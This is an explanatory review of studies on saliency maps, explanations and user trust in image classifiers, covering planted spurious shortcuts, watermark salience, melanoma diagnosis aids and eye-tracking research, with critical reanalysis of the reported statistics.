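After every ten images, participants rated the statement "I trust that the AI has learned the correct rule for classifying such images" on a five-point scale. An analysis of variance tested whether the ratings changed over the three blocks. The last column is the share of the variation in ratings that the block accounts for, calculated from the published *F* values.

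| Explanations | Change in trust over the three blocks | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| None | *F*(2, 96) = 33.83, *p* < 0.001 | 41% |
| Right rule | *F*(2, 104) = 23.19, *p* < 0.001 | 31% |
| Wrong rule | *F*(2, 105) = 1.62, *p* = 0.20 | 3% |

In the first two groups, trust was higher after the last block, in which all ten answers were correct, than after either earlier block (*p* < 0.001 for each comparison). In the wrong-rule group, trust did not change significantly after that block.

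At the end, everyone filled in a full Trust in Automation questionnaire, and the scores differed between the groups (*F*(2, 99) = 10.10, *p* < 0.001). The wrong-rule group trusted the model less than the group without explanations (*p* = 0.0016) and the right-rule group (*p* = 0.0003). The paper shows the groups' scores only in a chart, but it reports that people familiar with AI averaged 2.82 out of 5 and the others averaged 2.51 (*p* = 0.009). Wrong explanations had a similar effect on both (*p* = 0.75 for the interaction).

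People who see that a model is accurate but has bad reasons trust it less because of those reasons. This is better evidence than the husky experiment, which had neither a good classifier nor a group without explanations. Explanations alone did not make people suspicious in the plant-disease study, since the right-rule group kept its trust. But right explanations did not raise the final score significantly above that of the group without explanations.

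The table makes the lack of a rise in the wrong-rule group look more certain than it is. The analysis treated each person's three ratings as coming from three different people, which usually makes a change harder to detect. The question was also about whether the model had learned the correct rule, so people who had just seen the model's explanation of a wrong rule could answer "no" simply because they had understood it. The final questionnaire is better evidence about trust because it is broader.

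Another problem is that the two rules disagree on a quarter of all possible 3 × 3 images. If the last ten images included any of these, a model following the wrong rule could not have got them all right. Some participants may then have lost trust because they noticed that the dots did not fit the answers.

Nobody in this experiment corrected the model or saw it corrected, so the experiment can't show whether correction restores trust. Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan in which letting people correct a model lowered their trust in it.

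### Trust after a visible error

Outside experiments, people often have no explanation and see only whether the answers are right. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a single error matters. Its 364 participants imagined being either a military operator or a social media moderator, saw a classifier label 14 images, and learned after each one whether the label was right.

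The classifier made either no error or one false alarm, labelling something harmless as dangerous. The error was either mild or severe, and came first, last or at a random point. Another 117 people had judged the severity beforehand. Participants then rated their trust on a five-point scale.

| Average trust, out of 5 | Error first | Error at random point | Error last | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
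| Severe error | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Mild error | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

The two groups in the last column saw no error, so the difference of 0.14 between them gives an idea of how much these averages vary by chance. Mild errors hardly affected trust, whenever they came. A severe error at the end lowered it by 0.68 points compared with no error, although the classifier had been right on the previous 13 images. The effect of timing depended on severity (*F*(3, 348) = 4.34, *p* = 0.005), but this interaction was no longer significant when Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no error (*p* = 0.08).

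They also conclude that late, severe errors damage trust more in a military setting, but the direct test for a difference between the settings was not significant (*p* = 0.58). Such an error lowered trust by 0.85 points for the military operators (*p* = 0.0003) and by a nonsignificant 0.55 for the moderators, but a significant drop in only one setting doesn't show that the settings differ.

These results are more consistent with those of Pesenti and colleagues than they first appear. Misplaced boxes on blurred faces are mild errors, and the timing of mild errors made little difference in either study. The results are also relevant to the 3 × 3 images, where the model made its mistakes early and got its last ten answers right. That order should have favoured trust, yet the people who saw the wrong rule still did not come to trust the model.

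Two users of the same classifier with a shortcut could therefore trust it to different degrees just because one saw it make a serious error on a conflicting image more recently.

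## A blinded test: do explanations reveal an unknown shortcut?

Most people who saw explanations of the husky classifier named the snow, but two visible mistakes had already hinted at it. Someone who checks a finished model usually gets no such hint. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a network that detects knee arthritis in X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the images. To find out whether explanations would reveal the tag, they compared the explanations of good and faulty models numerically, then asked 200 people to judge such models. They concluded that explanations can confirm a visible shortcut the user already suspects but do not reliably reveal an unsuspected one.

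### Planting the shortcuts

The models had three tasks: sorting X-rays of children's hands into five age groups, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. For each faulty model, the researchers added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. The tag, for example, went on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

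Adebayo and colleagues then checked that the model had learned the shortcut. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model did not assign to the chosen class, added the signal, and measured the share that the model now assigned to that class. They called this share the "spurious score". If adding a tag to 100 hand X-rays changes the model's prediction to "pre-puberty" for 90 of them, the score is 0.90. They called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class. They acknowledge that a normal model could still rely on some other shortcut in the data.

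They tested three types of explanation:

- Saliency maps, from four methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. Guided Backpropagation passes only positive signals back through the network.
- TCAV, which tests a concept that the user chooses. The user collects images that show the concept, such as a tag, and a simple classifier learns to tell the network's internal activity on these images from its activity on others. TCAV then measures how strongly a change in that direction affects the score for a class.
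- Influence functions, which rank the training images by how much the model's error on a given test image would change if each training image counted for more.

### Detection, false alarm and cause for concern

For the saliency maps, the researchers measured the similarity of pairs of maps on a standard scale. They describe 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Different pairs answer different questions:

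- Detection compares a spurious model's map of an image that contains the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high score is good.
- False alarm compares a normal model's map of such an image with the spurious model's map. A variant compares it with the ideal map. A high score is bad, because the map suggests a shortcut that the model doesn't use.
- Cause for concern compares the two models' maps of an image without the signal. A high score is bad here too, because the faulty model's map looks like a good model's map and gives the user no warning.

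The table shows the scores for the hand X-rays. The false-alarm column uses the comparison with the ideal map.

| Method | Detection, tag | False alarm, tag | Cause for concern, tag | Detection, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

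All four methods marked the tag when the model relied on it, but they also marked it to some extent when the model ignored it. On the dog photographs, the plain-gradient maps of normal models matched the tag slightly better than those of spurious models (0.76 against 0.71). A user who saw the tag highlighted in these maps would have learned almost nothing about whether the model relied on it.

None of the methods detected the blur well. This result is uncertain, because another table in the appendix lists values from 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur on the same X-rays, and the abbreviation used there seems to refer to the same comparison. The paper does not explain the difference.

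Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that the maps give no warning when the signal is unknown. Their scale does not clearly support this, since three of the four cause-for-concern scores for the tag are in the "weak similarity" range. The faulty models' maps did look different from the normal models' maps, but the engineer in the example has only one model and so can't make that comparison. Maps from two normal models trained from different random starting points might also differ, and the paper doesn't report how similar they are.

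When the researchers tested for each shortcut, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between the spurious and the normal models. TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, but the user has to think of the tag before testing for it. A related method, ACE, finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments. When the researchers tried this kind of segmentation, it isolated the tag in only 25% of images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

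A common check on influence functions is the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the same class as the test image. This share rose when a model relied on the signal, so the check made the faulty model look better. A user could still discover the tag by noticing it in all the top-ranked images, but only if she started from a tagged test image.

### The user study

The 200 participants were 30 machine-learning researchers, 21 practitioners, 50 people with major familiarity with the field, 47 with limited familiarity and 52 with none. They judged normal and spurious dog-breed classifiers using either one of the three types of explanation or the predictions alone. The saliency maps came from SmoothGrad. One randomly chosen group received a warning about possible spurious signals, and the other received none. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use,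 from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Median rating | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The spurious model's median rating was below the midpoint of the scale only among participants who had both the warning and TCAV explanations. Without a warning, no type of explanation led participants to reject the model.

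Calling the explanations "ineffective" is still a little too strong. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave the spurious model a median rating of 4. The median was 3 for each type of explanation, and the paper marks all three lower ratings as statistically significant. The SmoothGrad and TCAV groups gave the normal model a median of 4, so they seem to have noticed some difference between the models. The influence-function group gave every model a median of 3, which looks like general doubt, a possibility the husky experiment could not rule out.

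The median on a five-point scale is also a crude measure. Among people who got a warning but no explanation, the spurious model had a higher median rating than the normal one.

People's ratings of whether a model is fit to deploy may also fail to show what they have understood about it. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) found that people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. For the main study, the researchers therefore asked participants directly which attributes the model used.

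### Explanations against a plain display of images

Sixt and colleagues drew two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. The core feature is leg position. One pair of legs points inward on a Peeky and outward on a Stretchy. When the legs are in between, colour helps, because Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. Stretchies also tend to have rounder blocks. The background colour and the animal's posture are unrelated to the label.

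Because software drew the pictures, the researchers could change one attribute at a time and see how the model's output changed. Changing the legs reversed its answer in 41.7% of cases, colour in 7.1%, block shape in 3.9%, bending the body in 3.6% and background in 2.6%. Changes in shape pushed the model's score in a fairly consistent direction, while the effect of bending was random. The researchers therefore counted legs, colour and shape as relevant.

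Each participant saw one of three displays:

- a grid of 50 images in five columns, from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy", with no explanation;
- counterfactuals, in which each row shows one picture changing gradually as the model's score moves from one animal towards the other;
- concepts that an algorithm had found in the network, each with example images and highlighted regions.

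Participants then marked five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the model, so guessing would score 50%. The analysis covers 192 of the 240 people who completed the study, excluding those who copied their written answers or badly misunderstood the task. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Display | All five | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
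| Image grid | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 93.0% | 95.8% | 70.4% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 100.0% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% |

Neither type of explanation significantly beat the plain grid overall. The counterfactuals were 3.7 points ahead, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.441). They did help people find the colour shortcut (*p* = 0.033), but they made people worse at judging the background (*p* = 0.033). Sixt and colleagues had not planned these single-attribute comparisons in advance, though they corrected for the number of tests.

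The explanations themselves caused the trouble with the background. The counterfactual pictures changed its colour slightly, by 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.662 for the legs. Of the 21 participants who mentioned the background change, 12 concluded that the background mattered.

The concept group did worse than guessing on every attribute. About 81% called the background relevant, but only 46% called the legs relevant, though the legs mattered most. The highlighting often covered the whole animal, so it could not separate attributes in the same place, such as colour and shape. Heatmaps have the same limitation, but no group saw ordinary saliency maps, so the study is only indirect evidence about them.

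Some participants in every group also expected a rule without exceptions. They argued that colour couldn't matter because both animals came in both colours, and most of them missed the colour shortcut. Real shortcuts usually have exceptions too. In Waterbirds, someone reasoning this way could dismiss the background after seeing one duck on land.

### Watermarks that attract importance anyway

A map can mislead because a region may stand out in it for reasons unrelated to what the model learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. They made three versions of the training data:

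- an informative version, with the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats;
- a noise version, with the watermark on half of each;
- a version without watermarks.

Networks trained on the informative version used the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on test photographs with the same link between watermark and label, but 0.79 when cats and dogs had the watermark equally often. Networks trained on the noise version scored 0.89 on both.

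If saliency maps showed what a network had learned, the watermark should stand out much more for the first kind of network. Clark and colleagues divided the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture, so a value of 1 means that the area has average importance. They used five saliency methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP. The value was typically around 2 when the photograph had a watermark and around 1 when it did not, regardless of how the network had been trained.

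Across the informative and noise versions, the presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained 61 to 70% of the variation in this value, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained 2 to 3%. The watermark stood out most for networks trained without one. Even an edge-detection filter, which involves no network, produced similar maps.

Some of this importance may be real. A watermark covers part of the picture, so a network may have to adjust for it even if it is unrelated to the label. Watermarks can also worsen the predictions of a network that has never seen one. The AUC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test photographs had them. The map may therefore correctly show that the watermark affected the output, but it would still be a poor guide to whether the network relies on a shortcut.

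Another of their tests is harder to explain this way. They repeated the experiment with the brightness values reversed, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels had low ones. The photographs and the networks' accuracy were essentially the same, but the watermark now lowered the importance that Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP assigned to its area. Integrated Gradients showed the same change for two of the three kinds of network. The other version of LRP and the fifth method, Deconvolution, still gave the watermark extra importance.

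The formula for Integrated Gradients suggests why:

importance of pixel *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × average gradient for pixel *i*

Here *x*ᵢ is the pixel's value and *b*ᵢ is its value in a reference picture, often zero everywhere. The average is taken along a straight path from the reference picture to the real one. Suppose a watermark pixel has the value 0.9 and a simple classifier adds 2 × *x* to the score for "dog". The pixel's contribution and its importance are both 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. With the code reversed, the same pixel has the value 0.1, and the equivalent classifier adds 2 − 2 × *x*. This still contributes 1.8, but the importance is now 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2, which is a ninth of its earlier size if the sign is ignored. The basic LRP rule also multiplies a signal by a weight.

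Clark and colleagues used one network design and default settings and did not test Grad-CAM, so the result may not hold for every type of map. They suggest that the watermark in the well-known horse photographs may have stood out on the map because it was visually conspicuous. That is a fair objection to relying on the map, but Lapuschkin and colleagues' edited pictures show that the horse classifier did use the watermark.

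### Does background focus prove a fault?

Even an accurate map needs interpretation. *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner et al., 2025), a study of vision systems for self-driving vehicles, questions the common assumption that a classifier is sound if its map marks the object and faulty if it marks the background. Sielemann and colleagues describe the usual check as using a method such as SHAP or Grad-CAM to estimate how much each region affected the answer, then combining the map with ground-truth information about the image. Their study measures the background's effect on classification separately from its effect on feature importance.

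An explanation map can highlight the background for several reasons. Suppose it marks the sky around a road sign. The classifier may use blue sky as a clue to the type of sign, or it may need the contrast with the sky to find the sign's outline. The map may also be responding to a bright edge. Only the first is a shortcut, and a classifier that relies on it will fail when the same sign stands in front of a brick wall. To test for the shortcut, researchers have to change the background, keep the sign, and see whether the classifier's answer changes.

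Conversely, a map concentrated on the object does not show that a network ignores the background. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) describes networks trained on pet photographs in which the background was correlated with the species. On a test set without this correlation, their accuracy fell to chance (50 to 52%), and swapping the background reversed about 74% of their answers. Yet their class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM, were concentrated on the animal. As with the sugar beet leaves, a marked position on the animal may also carry information from its surroundings. These networks would have passed a check that only measured how much of the map fell on the animal.

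### When a map does help

Maps do work in simpler cases. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives an example in which every training image of a car had a white 5 × 5 pixel marker in the top left corner, and no training image of a cat did. The model was right on 98.0% of marked test images but only 63.0% of clean ones. On marked images, the brightest point of the map fell on the marker 96% of the time with a basic saliency method and 100% of the time with Grad-CAM. The textbook adds that such tools can catch a shortcut "only if you know to check".

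Adebayo and colleagues' guidance makes this condition more precise. A saliency map can confirm that a model relies on a spurious feature if:

- the feature is visible, like a tag or a stripe;
- the user suspects this feature and looks at maps of images that contain it;
- the map explains the score for the class that the feature accompanied in training.

The user also must know the subject well enough to recognise that the feature is spurious. She needs a comparison too, such as the model's answers with and without the feature, because Clark and colleagues' maps often marked harmless watermarks. Even then, people may not act on what they see. In the user study, participants who had both a warning and SmoothGrad maps still gave the spurious model a neutral rating of 3.

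A user who already suspects a tag can measure the shortcut directly, without a map, by pasting the tag onto other images and counting the changed answers, as the researchers did for their spurious score. Maps would be most useful for revealing shortcuts that users don't yet suspect, and here the evidence is less negative than Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion suggests. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes that conclusion, arguing that some explanations may detect unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a way to compare types of explanation on this task.

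The cause-for-concern measure also covers only images without the spurious signal, but in practice test images often contain it too. The horse tag, for example, was unknown but common enough to show up in a handful of maps.

In the textbook example, even on clean images without the marker, Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the empty corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the basic method. An engineer who saw the same empty corner marked in picture after picture would have good reason to investigate. A blurred background gives no such clue, because a map that marks the background looks the same whether the model uses the blur or the scenery.

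## Melanoma diagnosis: when the model looks where the doctor looks

Melanoma causes most skin-cancer deaths, and even dermatologists struggle to tell an early melanoma from a nevus, a harmless mole. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, trained a classifier to tell the two apart by features that dermatologists use, then tested it with 116 clinicians. The clinicians trusted the classifier slightly more when they saw explanations of its predictions, especially when it predicted melanoma and the explanation matched the reasons they had given. The explanations did not make their diagnoses significantly more accurate.

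### A classifier with a dermatologist's reasons

A saliency map shows where in an image a classifier's evidence was, but not what it was. Chanda and colleagues call this the interpretability gap and warn that it invites confirmation bias. A dermatologist who sees something suspicious in the marked part of a mole will probably assume that the classifier used it, but the classifier might have used a ruler or a surgeon's ink mark in the same area.

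To close the gap, the researchers compiled a list of established diagnostic criteria. For example, grey patterns and thick branched lines indicate melanoma, while a single pattern in a single colour indicates a nevus. Fourteen dermatologists, who knew the confirmed diagnosis for each of 3,611 images, named the criteria that supported it and outlined where they saw them. A ResNet-50 classifier learned to detect these criteria, and it classifies a lesion as melanoma when it detects at least two melanoma criteria. An extra term in the training loss penalised Grad-CAM maps that did not match the dermatologists' outlines.

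Each clinician then diagnosed the same 15 images (one of them a repeat) three times, at least two weeks apart:

1. Alone. The clinicians also named their criteria, outlined the regions, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.
2. With the classifier's diagnosis. From this phase on, they also rated their trust in the classifier's decision from 1 to 10.
3. With the diagnosis and an explanation, which named the criteria, outlined where the classifier had found them, and indicated how strong the evidence was.

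### How to calculate overlap

Chanda and colleagues measured overlap with the Sørensen–Dice coefficient (DSC), which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. For the named criteria, the formula is

DSC = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of criteria that both the clinician and the classifier named, FP the number that only the classifier named, and FN the number that only the clinician named. Suppose a dermatologist names grey patterns, white lines and black dots at the edge, while the classifier names grey patterns and thick branched lines. They share one criterion, so the coefficient is 2 ÷ (2 + 1 + 2) = 0.4.

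For regions, the formula is

DSC = (2Σ*ab* + ε) ÷ (Σ*a* + Σ*b* + ε)

Here *a* is the clinician's outline, *b* is the Grad-CAM map, and ε is a smoothing term, small enough to ignore in this invented example with six image cells:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's outline, *a* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM map, *b* | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.5 |
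| Product, *ab* | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |

The overlap is 2 × 1.8 ÷ (3 + 2.5) = 0.65.

A low coefficient does not always mean that the classifier used the wrong place. If the clinician outlines a whole mole covering ten cells and the map marks only two cells, both inside the outline and each with a value of 1, the coefficient is only 2 × 2 ÷ (10 + 2) = 0.33. The coefficients are therefore more useful for comparisons than on their own.

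The overlap in regions between the clinicians and the classifier averaged 0.48, compared with 0.39 for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained without the dermatologists' annotations. Their criteria overlapped by only 0.27, but two clinicians who diagnosed the same image overlapped by just 0.28. Chanda and colleagues describe their classifier as strongly aligned with clinicians, but it is more accurate to say that it agreed with them on criteria about as little as they agreed with each other.

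### Trust, confidence and accuracy

| | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the classifier | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the classifier was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The diagnosis alone helped the clinicians considerably. The explanation added only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance (*P* = 0.34). The clinicians agreed with the classifier a little more often when they saw explanations (*P* = 0.009). They also agreed more often with its mistakes, but that increase was not significant (*P* = 0.126).

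The clinicians did better with the classifier's help than without it, but still worse than the classifier alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 81%. Their assisted performance fell well short of complementarity.

Chanda and colleagues report that the explanations raised trust by 17.52% and confidence by 12.25%, but these figures overstate the changes. In the published averages, trust rose from 6.72 to 6.95 out of 10 and confidence from 7.52 to 7.78, or about 3.5% each. The reported figures are probably higher because the researchers averaged the percentage change for each image, which counts a rise from 1 to 2 as +100% but a fall from 2 to 1 as only −50%.

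The explanations always came in the third phase, so some of the small rise may be due to practice with the task or familiarity with the classifier. Each explanation combined text, outlines and strength of evidence, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Agreement on the diagnosis mattered far more. Trust averaged 7.55 when the clinician's diagnosis matched the classifier's and 4.80 when it didn't. To isolate the effect of shared reasons, Chanda and colleagues used only cases with matching diagnoses to test whether trust rose with overlap. They measured overlap in named criteria, so their result doesn't cover overlap in regions.

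| Diagnosis given by both | Correlation between overlap and trust | *P* |
|---|---|---|
| Either | 0.087 | 0.01 |
| Melanoma | 0.23 | < 0.0001 |
| Nevus | −0.10 | 0.01 |

The two measures share less than 1% of their variation overall and about 5% for melanomas, based on the squared correlations. The paper gives the number of melanoma cases as both 366 and 567. Only 366 fits the total, but the melanoma correlation would be significant with either number.

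In the second phase, the clinicians could not see the classifier's reasons, and the overlap had no significant correlation with their trust (−0.05). This makes it less likely that they simply trusted the classifier more on lesions with obvious features.

The researchers attribute the result for nevi to the criterion "melanoma simulator", a nevus that looks like a melanoma. One annotator had chosen it for most nevi, so the classifier learned to give it often, and many participants disagreed with it. That could explain why the correlation for nevi wasn't positive, but it doesn't explain why it was negative.

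### What disagreement does to gaze

Ratings of trust depend on what people are willing and able to report. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) therefore tracked dermatologists' eyes. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, first with only the classifier's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with an explanation as well. Webcams tracked the eyes of 51 participants, and the other 25 wore eye trackers. The researchers had improved the classifier and now showed only its most confident explanation.

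This time the explanations did raise balanced accuracy, from 79.9% to 82.7% (*P* = 0.013). The researchers suggest that the earlier participants had too much to read and too many other tasks. But the gain was only 1.9 points larger than in the earlier study (2.8 versus 0.9), and the published *P* values imply a standard error of about 1.4 points for that difference, so it could be chance. Again, the explanations always came last. The classifier scored 86.5% on its own test set, which included the 16 images, so the dermatologists probably still did worse with its help than it would have done alone.

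The eye trackers counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one point.

| Average fixations per image | Same diagnosis as the classifier | Different diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 16.7 | 22.7 |

When dermatologists disagreed with the classifier's diagnosis, they made over a third more fixations than when they agreed, whether or not they saw an explanation. Chanda and colleagues interpret this as greater mental effort, perhaps because the dermatologists went back to check details. The fixation counts don't show whether the dermatologists also disagreed with the classifier about which region was relevant.

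Disagreement may not have caused all of the extra fixations. Difficult lesions could lead to both more fixations and more disagreement, although fixations correlated only weakly with difficulty (0.14 without explanations). Less experienced dermatologists made more fixations, and if they also disagreed with the classifier more often, part of the difference comes from the dermatologists rather than the images. The significance test treated the 753 cases as independent, even though each dermatologist contributed several, so it probably overstates the certainty. The counts in the second row could be higher because an explanation gives people more to look at.

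People may also look more at an image without having good reason to doubt the classifier. In *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, Peters and colleagues tested whether visual attention could reveal justified distrust. They estimated attention from how well participants could tell which of two events on a screen came first, rather than by tracking eye movements. Participants had less attentional capacity after wrong classifications than after right ones, but this did not help them judge whether a classification was right. How they divided their attention depended on how hard the images were to categorise, not on whether the classifier was correct. An interface that treated changes in attention as a warning sign might therefore react to difficult images as well as to wrong answers.

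### Gaze, outlines and clicks

To measure attention divergence, researchers need a record of what people look at or consider relevant. They usually get it in one of three ways:

- Eye tracking records where people look while they classify an image.
- Outlining asks people to draw around the regions they consider important, as in the 2024 melanoma study.
- Clicking asks people to uncover a blurred or hidden image piece by piece, so each click marks something they wanted to see.

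These methods can give different results for the same person and picture. An outline records what a person believes they use to recognise something, and that belief may be wrong. Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, explain that recording gaze avoids this problem. But people also tend to look at the centre of a picture and at conspicuous things unrelated to the task, and an outline leaves out such glances.

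In a 2019 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which Müller and colleagues describe, participants ranked 50 segments of a scene by their relevance for classifying it and put the main object first. Saliency maps for a network gave more weight to the surroundings. Other participants then saw the segments one at a time, in either the first participants' order or the network's, and needed fewer of them to recognise the scene with the network's order. People had evidently underestimated how much they rely on context.

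The measured divergence between people and a model therefore depends partly on how researchers measure people's attention. In earlier work by Müller's group, saliency maps were more similar to outlines people drew than to their gaze, particularly for pictures of single objects. For the same network, researchers would have found more divergence by tracking eyes than by asking people to draw outlines.

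### Judging a map by one's own

Overlap might matter to people because they compare a saliency map with the one they would have drawn themselves. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned this idea into a formula. Without an explanation, people expect the classifier to give the same answer they would. When they see a map, they compare it with the map they would draw for each possible label, and they shift towards the label with the better match:

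P(*c* | *e*, *x*) = p(*e* | *c*, *x*) × P(*c* | *x*) ÷ Σ p(*e* | *c*′, *x*) × P(*c*′ | *x*)

p(*e* | *c*, *x*) = λ exp[−λ(1 − *s*)]

P(*c* | *x*) is the probability a person assigns, before seeing map *e*, to the classifier labeling image *x* as *c*. P(*c* | *e*, *x*) is that probability after the person sees the map. The sum covers all possible labels *c*′. The similarity *s* compares *e* with the map people draw for *c* and is 1 for a perfect match. λ sets how strongly similarity affects the belief. With two labels, seeing the map multiplies the odds of the first against the second by exp[λ(*s*₁ − *s*₂)].

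In an invented example, a photograph shows a toaster and a quill pen. A person thinks there is a 70% chance that the classifier's label is "toaster" and a 30% chance of "quill". She then sees a map that mostly marks the pen. The map has a similarity of 0.7 to the one she would draw for "quill" and 0.2 to the one she would draw for "toaster". If λ is 4, the odds of "quill" rise by a factor of exp(4 × (0.7 − 0.2)) = 7.4, from 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 0.43 to 3.2. She now thinks there is a 76% chance that the label is "quill".

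Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 photographs, 59 of which a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Some participants outlined the regions that mattered for each of two labels. Others saw the photographs and predicted which label the network had chosen, 41 of them without saliency maps and 46 with them. In 73% of trials without maps, people expected the network to have chosen the correct label. The maps raised the accuracy of people's predictions by 14 percentage points on photographs that the network got wrong and lowered it by about 3 points on those it got right. The formula's predictions for individual photographs had a correlation of 0.86 with people's actual performance.

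Much of that correlation may come from the starting beliefs, which the researchers measured and put into the formula. Comparing the maps, the new part of the theory, reduced the prediction error significantly (*P* = 0.006), but the paper gives no correlation for the starting beliefs alone, so the maps' contribution to the 0.86 is unclear.

If the theory is right, someone who would outline the animal for both "wolf" and "husky" learns little from a map that marks the snow, because the map differs equally from both outlines. Only a person who already connects snow with wolves would shift towards "wolf". That would help explain why maps work better for people who already suspect the shortcut.

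The theory is about predicting a classifier's answers, not trusting them. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) came closer to measuring trust in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* by asking people how accurate they thought a classifier was. Sixty students looked at 40 photographs of cats and dogs labelled by a simulated classifier that was right on either 95% or 70% of them. A third of the students saw no explanations, a third saw boxes around telling features such as ears, eyes and snouts, and the rest saw boxes around the background or nondescript patches of fur. The researchers drew all the boxes by hand.

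The students then predicted, for 50 new photographs, whether the classifier would label each one correctly. Those who had seen meaningless boxes expected it to label fewer photographs correctly than those who had seen meaningful boxes (*p* < 0.01) or none (*p* < 0.001). They also gave lower percentage estimates of its accuracy, though only the difference from the group without boxes was significant. Meaningful boxes did not raise either measure above the level of the group without boxes. Schramowski and colleagues found the same asymmetry with their 3 × 3 images.

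Nourani and colleagues conclude that the students underestimated the classifier, but this is debatable for the new photographs. A classifier that recognises dogs by the grass behind them might do worse on new pictures, so a student who had noticed the grass had good reason to expect more mistakes. The experiment had no real classifier to run on the new photographs, so it can't show whether the students were too pessimistic. It also had only 60 students across six conditions, or about ten in each.

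### From divergence to fault

People tend to think less of a model when they see it use unexpected regions of an image. This is justified only if using such regions is a reliable sign of a fault. Müller and colleagues point out that low similarity between human attention and a saliency map could have at least three explanations: the network uses unsuitable regions, the map misrepresents what the network uses, or people are mistaken about what matters.

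The researchers tried to separate these possibilities by having people and a ResNet classify the same image segments. Each segment showed only the most important part of a picture, as determined by gaze, outlines, or one of two saliency methods, Grad-CAM and XRAI. People and the network largely agreed on which saliency segments were easy to classify. Grad-CAM's segments worked well for indoor scenes and landscapes but not for objects, while XRAI's showed the opposite pattern. But people and the network performed differently on the segments based on human attention.

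A region that is enough for a person to classify an image may therefore not be enough for a network, and vice versa. If so, a network may need to use regions that people ignore, and this difference alone is not a fault. However, the network classified cut-out segments, which are unlike ordinary photographs, so its performance on them may not show which regions it uses in a whole picture.

The saliency map can also be wrong. Müller and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues that compared maps of human eye movements with maps from four saliency methods. The eye-movement maps were a better guide to what affected the network's output, even though they contained no information about the network. In that case, the network and the people used similar regions, but a comparison between gaze and saliency maps would have wrongly suggested that they used different ones.

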